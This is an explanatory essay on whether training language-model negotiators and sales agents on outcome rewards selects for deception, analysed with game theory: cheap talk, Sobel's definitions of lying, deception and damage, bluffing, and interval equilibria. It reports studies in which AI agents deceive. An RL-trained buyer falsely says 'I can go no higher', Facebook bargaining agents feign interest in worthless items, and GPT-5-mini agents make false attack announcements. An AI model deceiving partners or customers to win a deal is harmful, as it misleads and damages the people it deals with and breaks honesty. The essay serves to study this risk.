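# Do rewards for winning over a partner select for deception? The game-theoretic arguments

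## The argument that rewarding results rewards deception, and the game used to test it

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use this method to make language models, the programs behind chatbots, better at bargaining and selling. The score is often an outcome reward, which measures only how the interaction ended, for instance in a low price or a completed sale, and not how the agent got there. Whether outcome rewards teach an agent to mislead its partners is partly a question for experiment. It is also a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists were modelling self-interested speakers and wary listeners decades before software could bargain.

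### A buyer trained on price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized language model to buy products from an online catalogue. The buyer had a private budget B. A second copy of the same model, which training left unchanged, played the seller and had a private cost C. For a deal at price P the buyer's reward was

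R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When the buyer's budget exceeded the seller's cost, the buyer earned 0 if it paid its whole budget and 1 if it drove the price down to the seller's cost. A buyer earned 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

Two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne show how training changed the buyer. The list price was $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, was refused, and then offered $56, truthfully saying that this was its maximum budget. The deal earned the buyer no reward. After 60 training steps, the buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, and the buyer earned a reward of about 0.79. Its budget was still $56, and it had written in its private notes before the final offer that $35 was viable. Some people would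 call "I can go no higher" a lie and others would call it ordinary haggling, but Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty.

At every step, the buyer attempted 64 products eight times each, and the algorithm changed the buyer by comparing its attempts at the same product. The attempts differed because a language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution. Suppose that six attempts at the cologne end at $50 and two at $30. The rewards are 0.18 and 0.79, with a mean of 0.34 across the eight attempts. Because the rewards for the $30 deals are well above the mean, the update makes what the buyer wrote in them more probable and what it wrote in the other six less probable. If the buyer wrote "I can go no higher" in a $30 deal, that sentence becomes more probable along with the rest of the buyer's text, whether or not it was true.

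### The argument in four premises

The general argument runs as follows.

1. The agent knows something that its partner does not.
2. The partner's action depends on what the agent says.
3. Some false or misleading message brings the agent a better result than the truth would.
4. Training strengthens whatever brings better results.

So training selects for deception, meaning messages that leave the partner with less accurate beliefs than another available message would have. The argument doesn't depend on malice in the agent or a bonus for lying.

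An early version of this argument accompanied the negotiating agents that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built at Facebook (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and neither could see what the items were worth to the other. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised for points. Lewis and colleagues found that agents feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could later "concede" it. In one dialogue, an agent asked for books that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up and took the two hats, which were worth a full 10 points to it. That agent also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each candidate line, so training alone does not account for the trick.

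The fourth premise has an exact form. Let p be the frequency with which the agent sends the misleading message, and let d be the extra reward that this message brings compared with the truth. The replicator equation, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, presents as the continuous-time limit of standard learning rules, gives a strategy a growth rate equal to its advantage over the current average. With two messages to choose from, it reduces to

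dp/dt = p(1 − p)d

The frequency rises whenever d is positive, however small, and falls whenever d is negative. It stays at zero if it starts there, because an agent that never tries a misleading message is never rewarded for one. Training a model to imitate people makes such messages rare but still possible. Lewis and colleagues describe their human negotiators as generally honest, and expected a deceptive line to have a low probability but possibly a high reward. Developers can also penalize a model for drifting from its original version. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, kept a small penalty and rewarded only profit, and their bargainers still became stronger and less honest.

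The third premise concerns the sign of d. Some recent evidence suggests that it is positive. *PieArena* (2026) analyses 3,270 runs of negotiations between language models, in which telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a 3.23 percentage-point larger share of the value at stake. This is a correlation, and it covers only negotiations that ended in a deal, so it leaves out cases where a lie drove the other side away. *Evolving Deception* (2026) makes the strongest claim in its subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins". Yet it also found that more deception did not bring more wins among agents that had not yet evolved. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate.

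### The rival position: it depends on the partner

Game theorists reply that d has no fixed sign, because the value of a message depends on who hears it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, model a speaker who tells the truth only when honesty serves their interests and a listener who expects this. When the incentive to lie is too strong, the listener stops attaching meaning to the words, so lying no longer works. A partner who discounts what the agent says can reduce d to zero, and one who walks away, or who remembers and punishes, can make it negative. On this view, the third premise holds only against partners whom the agent can exploit and who neither adjust nor retaliate.

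Farrell and Rabin also concede that real people seem to lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. If so, exploitable partners are common.

The bargaining experiments give some support to each side. The best agent of Lewis and colleagues reached agreement 94% of the time and averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against the fixed imitation of a human it had practised on. Against real people, it reached agreement 57% of the time and averaged 4.6. People often preferred no deal, which scored zero, to giving in to a stubborn opponent. They were reacting to repeated demands, though, and Lewis and colleagues do not report that anyone saw through a deception. Refusals also changed how the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues behaved. Its opening offers fell so low early on that the seller kept walking away, and the buyer then raised them. These refusals penalized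 low offers but not false statements that came with acceptable offers.

The trained buyer's success did not depend entirely on the seller it had practised against. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger model it had not faced before, it earned an average of 0.41. This was down from 0.77 against the familiar seller, but more than double the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same opponent. Low opening offers and patience may explain much of this result. GPT-5.4 also had no earlier dealings with this buyer from which to learn how far to trust its "best offer".

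### Players, beliefs and equilibrium

Deciding between the two positions requires a few concepts, which a hiring example from Farrell and Rabin illustrates. The players are the parties whose choices matter. In the example, they are Sally, who is looking for work, and a firm with a demanding job and an undemanding one. Private information is a fact that matters to both players but that only one of them knows. Here, only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. She is the sender, the player who knows and speaks, and the firm is the receiver, the player who listens and acts.

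A belief is a probability that a player attaches to something unknown. The firm begins at 0.5 for high ability. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after a piece of evidence:

P(high | evidence) = P(evidence | high) × P(high) / P(evidence)

If a test gives the right verdict 85% of the time, a verdict of "high" raises the firm's belief that Sally has high ability from 0.5 to 0.85. The same rule applies to what Sally says, but the firm also needs a view of when she would say it. If she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, the claim is equally likely either way, and the firm's belief stays at 0.5.

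A player's best response is the choice with the highest average payoff, given the player's beliefs and what the others do. In the example, the firm gains 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If the firm believes there is a 0.5 probability that Sally has high ability, the demanding job gives it an average of 0.5 and the undemanding job 1.5, so its best response is to offer the undemanding job.

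An equilibrium is a set of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Sally also wants the job that suits her. Then it is an equilibrium for her to report her ability truthfully and for the firm to believe her, because a false report would put her in the wrong job. Wolitzky (2024) lists the requirements for equilibrium in games of this type in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Every message the sender uses must be a best choice given how the receiver will react, every action the receiver takes must be best given its belief, and the beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule for every message the sender uses.

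### The sales game

A smaller game isolates the conflict in the four-premise argument. A seller has one used car. It is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7, and both players know these odds, but only the seller knows which kind of car it is. The seller says something, such as "good" or "bad". The buyer hears the message, cannot inspect the car, and decides whether to buy at a fixed price. The payoffs are:

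| | The buyer buys | The buyer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good car (probability 0.3) | Seller 1, buyer 1 | Seller 0, buyer 0 |
| Bad car (probability 0.7) | Seller 1, buyer −1 | Seller 0, buyer 0 |

Let q be the probability the buyer gives to the car being good when deciding whether to buy. The buyer's average payoff from buying is q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1), or 2q − 1. The buyer buys if this is zero or more, which means q is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, buying and refusing are worth the same, and the game assumes the buyer buys. On the initial odds alone, the average payoff from buying would be −0.4.

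Both players want the sale when the car is good, but only the seller wants it when the car is bad. The seller's preferences don't depend on the car's quality, so Wolitzky calls them state-independent. Garrido-Merchán uses the same numbers for a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

The basic game has only one round. Sending a message does not itself change the seller's payoff, and there is no penalty for a false statement. The seller gets 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, so a developer could train a sales agent directly on this payoff as an outcome reward. The seller knows something the buyer does not, and training on that reward pushes it towards saying whatever sells. Whether the seller's words influence the buyer at all, and whether misleading words sell more cars than true ones, depends on how the buyer interprets them,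 which the table does not specify.

### What is optimal, what is stable and what training reaches

Asking whether deception pays in such a game can mean asking whether it is optimal against a given partner, whether it is part of an equilibrium, or whether training leads to it. These questions can have different answers, as in a standard example called the stag hunt. Two hunters choose separately what to hunt. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 1. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Garrido-Merchán computed where two learners end up if they take turns adjusting to each other and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the pair spends more than 99.9% of its time hunting hare, the equilibrium that is worse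 for both.

An agent trained against a frozen partner learns only what works best against that partner. The partner is a fixed part of the environment, so each gain in reward moves the agent closer to a best response to it. The buyer in the cologne example learned this way, and so did the agents of Lewis and colleagues, who froze one side because updating both made the agents' language drift away from human English. When both sides learn, the best response keeps changing. At an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, but a particular training run isn't guaranteed to end at one.

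The seller's optimal message in the sales game therefore depends on the buyer. In an equilibrium analysis, the buyer's interpretation of the word "good" can depend on when the seller uses it. Predicting what a trained seller will do also requires knowing which buyers it faced in training and whether they were learning too.

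## Lying, misleading, withholding, vagueness and bluffing

The seller of a bad car can call it good, praise its new tyres, keep quiet, or give a vague range for the cost of repairs. Any of these might sell the car, but only the first is plainly a lie. Whether training selects for deception therefore depends partly on which of these tactics count as deception. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2020) distinguishes lying, deception and damage, which people mix up in everyday speech. Lying depends on what words mean, deception on what the listener comes to believe, and damage on what the listener loses.

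### Sobel's definitions

In Sobel's model, the sender knows the state of the world, θ, and sends a message, m. In the sales game, θ is the car's quality. Some messages have a meaning that both players understand, of the form "the state is in the set Θ₀".

A message with that meaning is a lie given θ if θ is not in Θ₀. It is true if θ is in Θ₀, and it is the whole truth if Θ₀ contains only θ. The definition does not depend on the speaker's motives or the listener's reaction. Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive, but Sobel cites a survey by Coleman and Kay in which subjects judged eight short stories. The subjects' judgments of whether a statement was a lie depended most on whether the speaker believed it was false.

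For deception, let μ(θ | m) be the probability that the receiver gives to state θ after hearing m. The message m is deceptive given θ if the sender had another message n, with μ(θ | n) above zero, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no probability at all. In other words, m leaves the receiver with the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with something entirely false. Sobel calls m strongly deceptive if n would have produced different beliefs and moved the receiver from where m left them straight towards the truth:

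μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(θ)

I(θ) stands for certainty that the state is θ. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two states, as in the sales game. A message is then deceptive whenever another message would have led the buyer to assign a higher probability to the true state.

Damage concerns payoffs. If y(m) is the receiver's action after m, and U(θ, y) is the receiver's payoff from action y in state θ, then m is damaging given θ when some other message n satisfies

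U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n))

Sobel's full version also lets the sender take an action of their own, and holds that action fixed in this comparison. The sales game has no such action.

### Lies that fool nobody and truths that mislead

Suppose the seller always says the car is "good", and the buyer assigns a probability of 0.3 to the car being good whatever the seller says. When the car is bad, the seller is lying. But the lie does not deceive the buyer, because no other message would have produced a more accurate belief.

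That verdict reverses if the buyer would believe a seller who admitted that the car was bad, even though no seller ever does. Saying "good" is then deceptive, because it leaves the buyer's probability of a bad car at 0.7, when admitting the truth would have raised it to 1. It still does no damage, since the buyer refuses the car either way.

Some lies still give accurate information. If every referee calls a good student "outstanding" and an outstanding one "the best in years", a reader who knows the custom learns exactly how good each student is. Sobel notes that people sometimes call exaggeration "puffery" when the audience fully expects and discounts it.

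Sobel (2023) uses a US Federal Trade Commission case in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* as an example of a true statement that misleads. Kellogg advertised that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, and cited a study. Half the children in the study became no more attentive, and only 10% improved significantly. The Commission argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false. Describing the evidence fully would have given parents more accurate beliefs, so the advertisement meets Sobel's definition of deception even though it contains no lie.

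### When deception must do damage

Deception does no damage if it leaves the receiver's action unchanged. Sobel proves that strong deception always damages a receiver who responds optimally to their beliefs if no action that is best after m is also best after n. The proof uses the fact that shifting belief straight towards the truth never lowers the payoff that the receiver's best action earns in the true state. In the sales game, a buyer persuaded to take a bad car gets a payoff 1 lower than if they had received an honest warning, which they would have believed.

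With three or more states, the weaker kind of deception can leave the receiver better off. Imagine a car that may be perfect, slightly faulty or a wreck. It is worth 1 to the buyer in the first two cases and −3 if it is a wreck. The car is in fact slightly faulty, and the seller has just two messages:

- After one, the buyer thinks a slight fault and a wreck equally likely. Buying would bring −1 on average, so the buyer refuses.
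- After the other, the buyer gives 0.6 to perfect, 0.2 to a slight fault and 0.2 to a wreck. Buying brings 0.2 on average, so the buyer accepts and gains 1.

The second message is deceptive, because it cuts the probability of the truth from 0.5 to 0.2, yet the buyer benefits from it.

Sobel's later work handles such cases by defining deception relative to the decision being made. When a buyer is deciding whether to buy an item, a message is deceptive if it makes an acceptable item seem less likely to be acceptable than another message would have, or makes an unacceptable item seem more likely to be acceptable. Under this definition, the second message does not deceive. Sobel shows that for such yes-or-no choices, one message is more deceptive than another exactly when it is more damaging across the whole class of such buyers, which makes the definition a natural one for sales agents.

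### Withholding and vagueness

In another of the Commission's cases, a company called Machinima paid YouTube video makers to include footage of Microsoft's Xbox in their reviews and asked them not to reveal the payments. The Commission had no evidence that the reviews were false, but it objected that viewers might have judged them differently had they known about the money. Under Sobel's definitions, staying silent about the payments was not a lie, but it was deceptive if disclosure would have given viewers a more accurate idea of the product.

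Whether this counts as deception depends on what we compare the viewers' beliefs with. If we instead compared them with what the viewers believed before seeing any video, a partial disclosure that taught them something would count as honest. Sobel rejects this alternative partly because it can leave a sender with no way to avoid deceiving.

The same comparison applies to vagueness. Suppose a seller knows that repairs will cost $700 and says "between $500 and $1,000", which is true but incomplete. If the buyer would have believed "$700", the vague answer is deceptive. If the buyer distrusts exact figures and would hear "$700" as only "somewhere between $500 and $1,000", the seller had no way to convey more, and the vague answer deceives nobody. The conflict of interest itself can cause this distrust, and in the standard models that conflict makes vague statements the most informative ones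 available.

### A bluff in one-bet poker

Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive act that the sender would not choose if the receiver knew the truth. Poker is the standard example, and a very small version of the game is enough to show how a bluff works.

A bettor and an opponent play for a pot of 1. The bettor is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and the opponent's hand beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 1. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by also putting in 1.

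Let b be the share of bets that the bettor makes with a weak hand. A call wins 2 against a bluff (the pot and the bettor's 1) and loses 1 against a strong hand, so on average it brings

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

The opponent gets 0 by folding. If b, the share of bets that are bluffs, is below one third, the opponent should always fold, but then the bettor should bluff with every weak hand. If b is above one third, the opponent should always call, and then the bettor should stop bluffing. In equilibrium, b is one third.

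Now let c be the probability that the opponent calls. A bluff wins the pot when the opponent folds and loses 1 when the opponent calls, which averages

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

Checking with a weak hand brings 0. The bettor is willing to mix bluffs and checks only if c is one half, so the opponent calls half the time. The bettor always bets a strong hand and bluffs with half of the weak hands.

The opponent knows all this. After a bet, they assign a probability of one third to a weak hand, and over many bets the hand is weak that often. But whenever the bettor is bluffing, the opponent assigns a probability of two thirds to the false belief that the hand is strong. A check would have revealed the weak hand, because the bettor never checks a strong one. The bet is therefore deceptive in Sobel's sense, and it is a bluff because the bettor would check if the opponent could see the cards. It is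 not a lie, since a bet has no accepted meaning that could be false.

The profit from bluffing comes through the strong hands. With a weak hand, the advantage of bluffing over checking is 1 − 2c, which is d in the growth equation, and in equilibrium it is zero. But an opponent who cannot rule out a bluff calls half the time, which raises the average profit from a strong hand from 1 to 1.5. If opponents knew that a bettor never bluffed, they would always fold to a bet, and the bettor would earn an average of 0.5 per deal, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium.

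### Does an expected false signal still deceive?

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) reserve the word "deception" for inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They would not apply it to the poker bluff, because the bluffer exploits an "imprecise—but not incorrect" belief. Under their definition, deception cannot occur in an ordinary equilibrium, where the receiver understands the sender's strategy. It requires a credulous receiver, such as an investor who takes an analyst's inflated recommendation at face value. Sobel replies that a receiver who understands the strategy perfectly can still end up further from the truth on a particular occasion because of what the sender chose to do.

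The same disagreement exists in the study of animal signals. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes an invented species of firefly. A patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash. When a mutant predator copies the flash, the approaching firefly's estimated probability of a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, which is a clear case of deception. Over generations the prey adapt, and they come to treat a flash as a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then moves the prey's estimate of that danger in the right direction, from 1/6 to 1/3.

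In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator's signal then no longer misleads, even though it seems deceptive. They defend the opposite verdict in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, where they develop a new account of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead its victims.

Replies to the forum post show why the probability of the true state can be a poor guide. In one example, a seeker wants an object that is equally likely to lie in any of four directions. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful and name the right direction, while the rest are hostile and name the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks the wrong way. Sobel's comparison classifies "south" as both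 deceptive and damaging, since "north" would have raised the probability of the truth to 2/3.

The firefly case is harder to classify. If the predator can only flash or stay dark, and darkness always means an empty patch, then staying dark would have lowered the prey's probability of a predator to zero. The flash is therefore not deceptive under Sobel's general definition. It is deceptive under the definition for yes-or-no choices, because it raises the probability of a mate, the only thing worth approaching, from 0 to 2/3. The second result is more useful because the predator exploits the prey's decision about whether to approach.

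Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel, each with their own view of which errors are serious. On this view, theories that define deception by its function, such as the philosopher Brian Skyrms's, label some cooperative signalling as deceptive. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* explains the framework with a game that Skyrms used. In two of its states, the receiver earns 10 for the matching action, 0 for the wrong one and 8 for a safe one. The sender does best when the receiver plays safe, so it sends the same signal in both states. The receiver takes the certain 8 over a gamble worth 5 on average. Skyrms counts the signal as deceptive, but one can equally describe it as a coarse code that leaves both players reasonably well off.

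The post accepts much of this, but still distinguishes signals shaped to reflect the world from signals shaped to control the listener's decisions. One commenter adds that deceivers depend on a code that most senders use honestly. Listeners who cannot easily tell honest senders from deceptive ones must tolerate being misled, discount everybody, or spend resources on checking. This fits a market in which a few trained agents mislead and most sellers do not.

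### People would rather evade than lie

Counting only false statements would miss much of what people do to mislead. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2025), in *Deceptive Communication*, tested this in three experiments with 3,615 participants. A wheel selected a red or a blue segment, and sometimes hid the colour from the sender. The sender earned £2 if the receiver guessed red and £1 otherwise, while the receiver earned £2 for a correct guess and £1 for a wrong one. A sender who saw blue chose between the truth and one alternative, which varied by group: lying directly that the segment was red, claiming not to know the colour, saying that the segment was more likely to be red than blue, or staying silent.

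In Warwick Business School's *Omission impossible*, 46% of senders chose the direct lie when that was their alternative to the truth. When the alternative was silence, 54% chose it, compared with 56% for the selective truth and 51% for feigned ignorance. Alempaki and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rates of feigned ignorance and direct lying. Feigned ignorance is also a lie by Sobel's definition, since the sender knew the colour.

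Senders chose evasion even though the direct lie persuaded more receivers than any evasion did, as senders themselves expected. Alempaki and colleagues attribute this choice to psychological factors, including the discomfort of saying something false and of looking dishonest. When senders knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done, the gap between lying and evasion shrank, but the selective truth remained more popular than the lie.

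An outcome reward includes none of these costs. Against these receivers, an agent rewarded only for red guesses would do best with the plain lie. If a developer then penalized only false statements, the agent could still use silence and selective truth, which also misled receivers.

### Bluffs, diversions and backstabs among language models

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, looked for different forms of dishonesty in a simulated contest over resources. In each run, 20 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared environment. In the relevant runs, the agents announced whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and sorted the false ones into three types.

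| Type | Announcement | Next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Attack on a named agent | No attack |
| Diversion | Attack on a named agent | Attack on a different agent |
| Backstab | No attack | Attack |

The agents made false announcements 44% of the time when their instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% of the time when the instructions said they were allowed to lie. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2% of all announcements, but the rate at which agents broke promises of peace also depends on how many such promises they made.

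These agents followed prompts and received no training in the game, so the results are a baseline, not an effect of reward. Bhandary and colleagues also use "lie" more loosely than Sobel does. An announced plan is a lie only if the agent did not intend to carry it out when it spoke, and an agent that saw its neighbours' strength change might have changed its mind. The study also did not measure what the other agents believed, which is needed to call an announcement deceptive. Its "bluff" is an empty threat, whether or not anyone took it seriously.

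### What the claim about training must specify

A claim that training selects for lies requires messages with accepted meanings and evidence of what the agent took to be true. *PieArena*'s link between lying and larger shares is of this kind. To show that training selects for deception, a researcher must also establish what the partner believed after the message and what they would have believed after a specific alternative. To show that it selects for damage, the researcher also needs the partner's payoffs. All three claims require a comparison with the agent before training, since GPT-5-mini often made false announcements without being rewarded for them.

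The claim should also specify how the partner interprets messages. Kartik and colleagues use "deception" to mean exploiting a mistaken view of the speaker's strategy. A partner in equilibrium has no such mistaken view, so it cannot be deceived in this sense. Under Sobel's definition, deception can persist even when the partner understands the strategy perfectly, as in the poker bluff.

Taken literally, the trained buyer's "I can go no higher" in the cologne negotiation was a lie, because the buyer had privately noted that $35 was viable. The transcript doesn't show whether the lie deceived the seller. That depends on what the seller then believed about the buyer's budget and what it would have believed had the buyer mentioned $35, and Liu and colleagues measured neither. The trained buyer paid $26 less than the untrained one, but the two also opened with very different offers, so the gap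 does not measure how much that one sentence cost the seller.

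## Why conflicting interests make rational talk vague

A wary listener considers under what circumstances a speaker would make a given statement, and the speaker chooses what to say with that in mind. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out the result of this mutual reasoning when the two sides' interests partly conflict. They studied cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect either side's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. They found that the sender can still convey some information, but only in vague terms, and can convey more when their interests are closer.

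### An adviser who always wants a little more

In the standard version of the model, the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action y. Their payoffs are

Receiver: −(y − θ)²

Sender: −(y − θ − b)²

The receiver does best when the action y equals θ, and the sender does best when it equals θ + b. Both players know b, the sender's bias, which is the distance between the actions they prefer. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a presidential adviser who knows how serious a conflict is and always wants to spend somewhat more on it than the president would. The two agree that a more serious conflict calls for more spending, and disagree only about the amount.

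After any message, the receiver's best action is the average value of θ given that message. The average squared error is the variance of θ around that average plus the squared distance between the action y and the average. The receiver controls only the distance, and makes it zero by setting y equal to the average.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose b is 0.1, θ is 0.4, the sender reports θ exactly, and the receiver believes the report. The receiver then takes the action 0.4, but the sender wants 0.5 and can get it by reporting 0.5. A receiver who expects this will subtract 0.1 from every report, and the sender will then add 0.2. As Farrell and Rabin point out, if the receiver discounts every claim by some amount c, the sender can exaggerate by b + c.

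Full honesty is not an equilibrium in any language. If a code let the receiver work out θ exactly, the message the sender uses when θ is 0.5 would lead to the action 0.5, and the sender would also send that message when θ is 0.4.

Farrell and Rabin trace the problem to the assumption that meaningful talk must be precise. If messages are vague enough that the receiver can form only a few different beliefs, any exaggeration may be too large to tempt the sender.

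### Why messages name intervals

When the sender can bring about either of two actions by choosing its words, it prefers the one closer to θ + b. It therefore chooses the lower action when θ is below some cut-off and the higher action when θ is above it. The same holds for every such pair of actions, so a message can reveal only which interval θ lies in.

Neighbouring actions must also be at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. At the cut-off between two actions, the sender's ideal action is b above the state and halfway between the two. The lower action is an average of states below the cut-off, so it is at least b below that ideal, and the higher action must be equally far above it. Wolitzky proves a similar result for a wider class of payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that interval equilibria exist, but confirmed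 the theorem and repaired the proof.

To find the boundaries, divide the range into N intervals with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. A receiver who learns that θ is in interval j chooses the midpoint of that interval:

y_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j) / 2

At each boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the actions on either side:

t_j + b = (y_j + y_{j+1}) / 2

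Substituting the midpoints into this condition gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The sender is tempted to overstate, so high claims have to be vaguer than low ones. Since the lengths add up to 1, the boundaries are

t_j = j/N − 2bj(N − j)

The lowest interval must have a positive length, which requires 2bN(N − 1) to be less than 1. The largest possible number of intervals is therefore

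N_max = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

### A bias of 0.1

With b = 0.1, two intervals are possible because 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than 1, but three are not because 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.2. The two intervals meet at 1/2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high".

A sender at exactly 0.3 wants the action 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between them. A sender at 0.25 wants 0.35 and prefers the lower action. A sender at 0.35 wants 0.45 and prefers the higher one, even though 0.65 is well above its ideal.

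The receiver's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing and zero under full honesty. The sender's average loss is higher by b², or 0.01, in each case. So the sender would also do better on average under full honesty, losing 0.01 instead of 0.041. It can't achieve this because the receiver knows that it would exaggerate if precise claims were believed.

An unreliable channel can reduce this loss. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a sender dispatches a carrier pigeon in only one of two states and the pigeon arrives half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender kept silent or the bird got lost. That uncertainty makes communication possible where reliable messages would fail. The paper also shows that, in the standard model, a small chance of garbled messages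 can improve the average result for almost every level of bias.

### Babbling

A bias of 0.1 also permits an equilibrium in which talk conveys nothing. The receiver ignores every message and always chooses 0.5, so the sender cannot gain by choosing one message over another and might as well say the same thing in every state. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

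Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both players are better off on average with the largest possible number of intervals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, propose choosing equilibria in which a sender in the lowest state would not gain by revealing it. With b = 0.1, a sender at 0 wants the action 0.1 but gets 0.5 under babbling. Revealing the state would bring the action 0, which is closer to 0.1, so babbling fails the test. The equilibrium with two intervals passes because the sender at 0 gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

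Gordon, Kartik and colleagues add an argument from learning in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (2022). If players must use strategies that keep messages and actions in order, repeatedly choosing best responses to each other leads them to a single equilibrium. Their arguments favour informative equilibria over babbling.

As the bias b grows, the lower interval shrinks. Its length, 1/2 − 2b, reaches zero at b = 0.25, and from there upwards only babbling remains. At b = 0.25, a sender in state 0 wants the action 0.25, which is halfway between the action it would get by revealing the state (0) and the action it would get if the receiver learned nothing (0.5). With any larger bias, even a sender in this lowest state prefers 0.5 to 0.

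### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Talk also conveys no information when interests are fully opposed. Suppose a hider knows which hand holds a coin, and a guesser wins the coin by picking that hand. If the coin were even slightly more likely to be in the left hand when the hider said "left", the guesser would pick left. The hider would then do better to say "left" only when the coin was in the right hand.

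In the general argument, the receiver can always ignore the messages, so talk cannot leave it worse off on average than babbling. The sender can always send the same message in every state, and the receiver's response to a constant message cannot beat its best uninformed choice. A sender that was losing more than this would switch to the constant message, so both players get exactly what babbling gives them. Wolitzky cautions that this holds only when the payoffs are exact opposites. Players who merely rank the actions in opposite order may care about them to different degrees, and then the result need not follow.

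### Senders who want the same thing whatever the truth

Salespeople, politicians and lawyers often want the same outcome whatever the facts are. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) analyse such senders in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*. If one message benefited the sender more than another, the sender would always choose it over the other, so all the messages the sender actually uses must benefit the sender equally.

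A speaker can still convey some information under this condition. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who wants at most one. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, which only the buyer knows. If the seller names the better product, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller earns the same from either product, so has no reason to name the worse one.

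Lipnowski and Ravid show that talk can convey information even when the sender has a favourite outcome. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank earns 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker adopts reform 1, and 0 if the law stays as it is. The lawmaker will adopt a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. If the lawmaker trusted the think tank, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

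In the best equilibrium for the think tank, it becomes credible by making its most self-serving message less informative. It recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one, and also one third of the time when it is not. When the lawmaker hears reform 2 recommended, the probability that it is good is therefore exactly 3/4. The lawmaker is then indifferent and adopts reform 2 half the time, which gives the think tank an average of 1. A recommendation of reform 1 is always correct, so the lawmaker follows it, which also gives the think tank 1.

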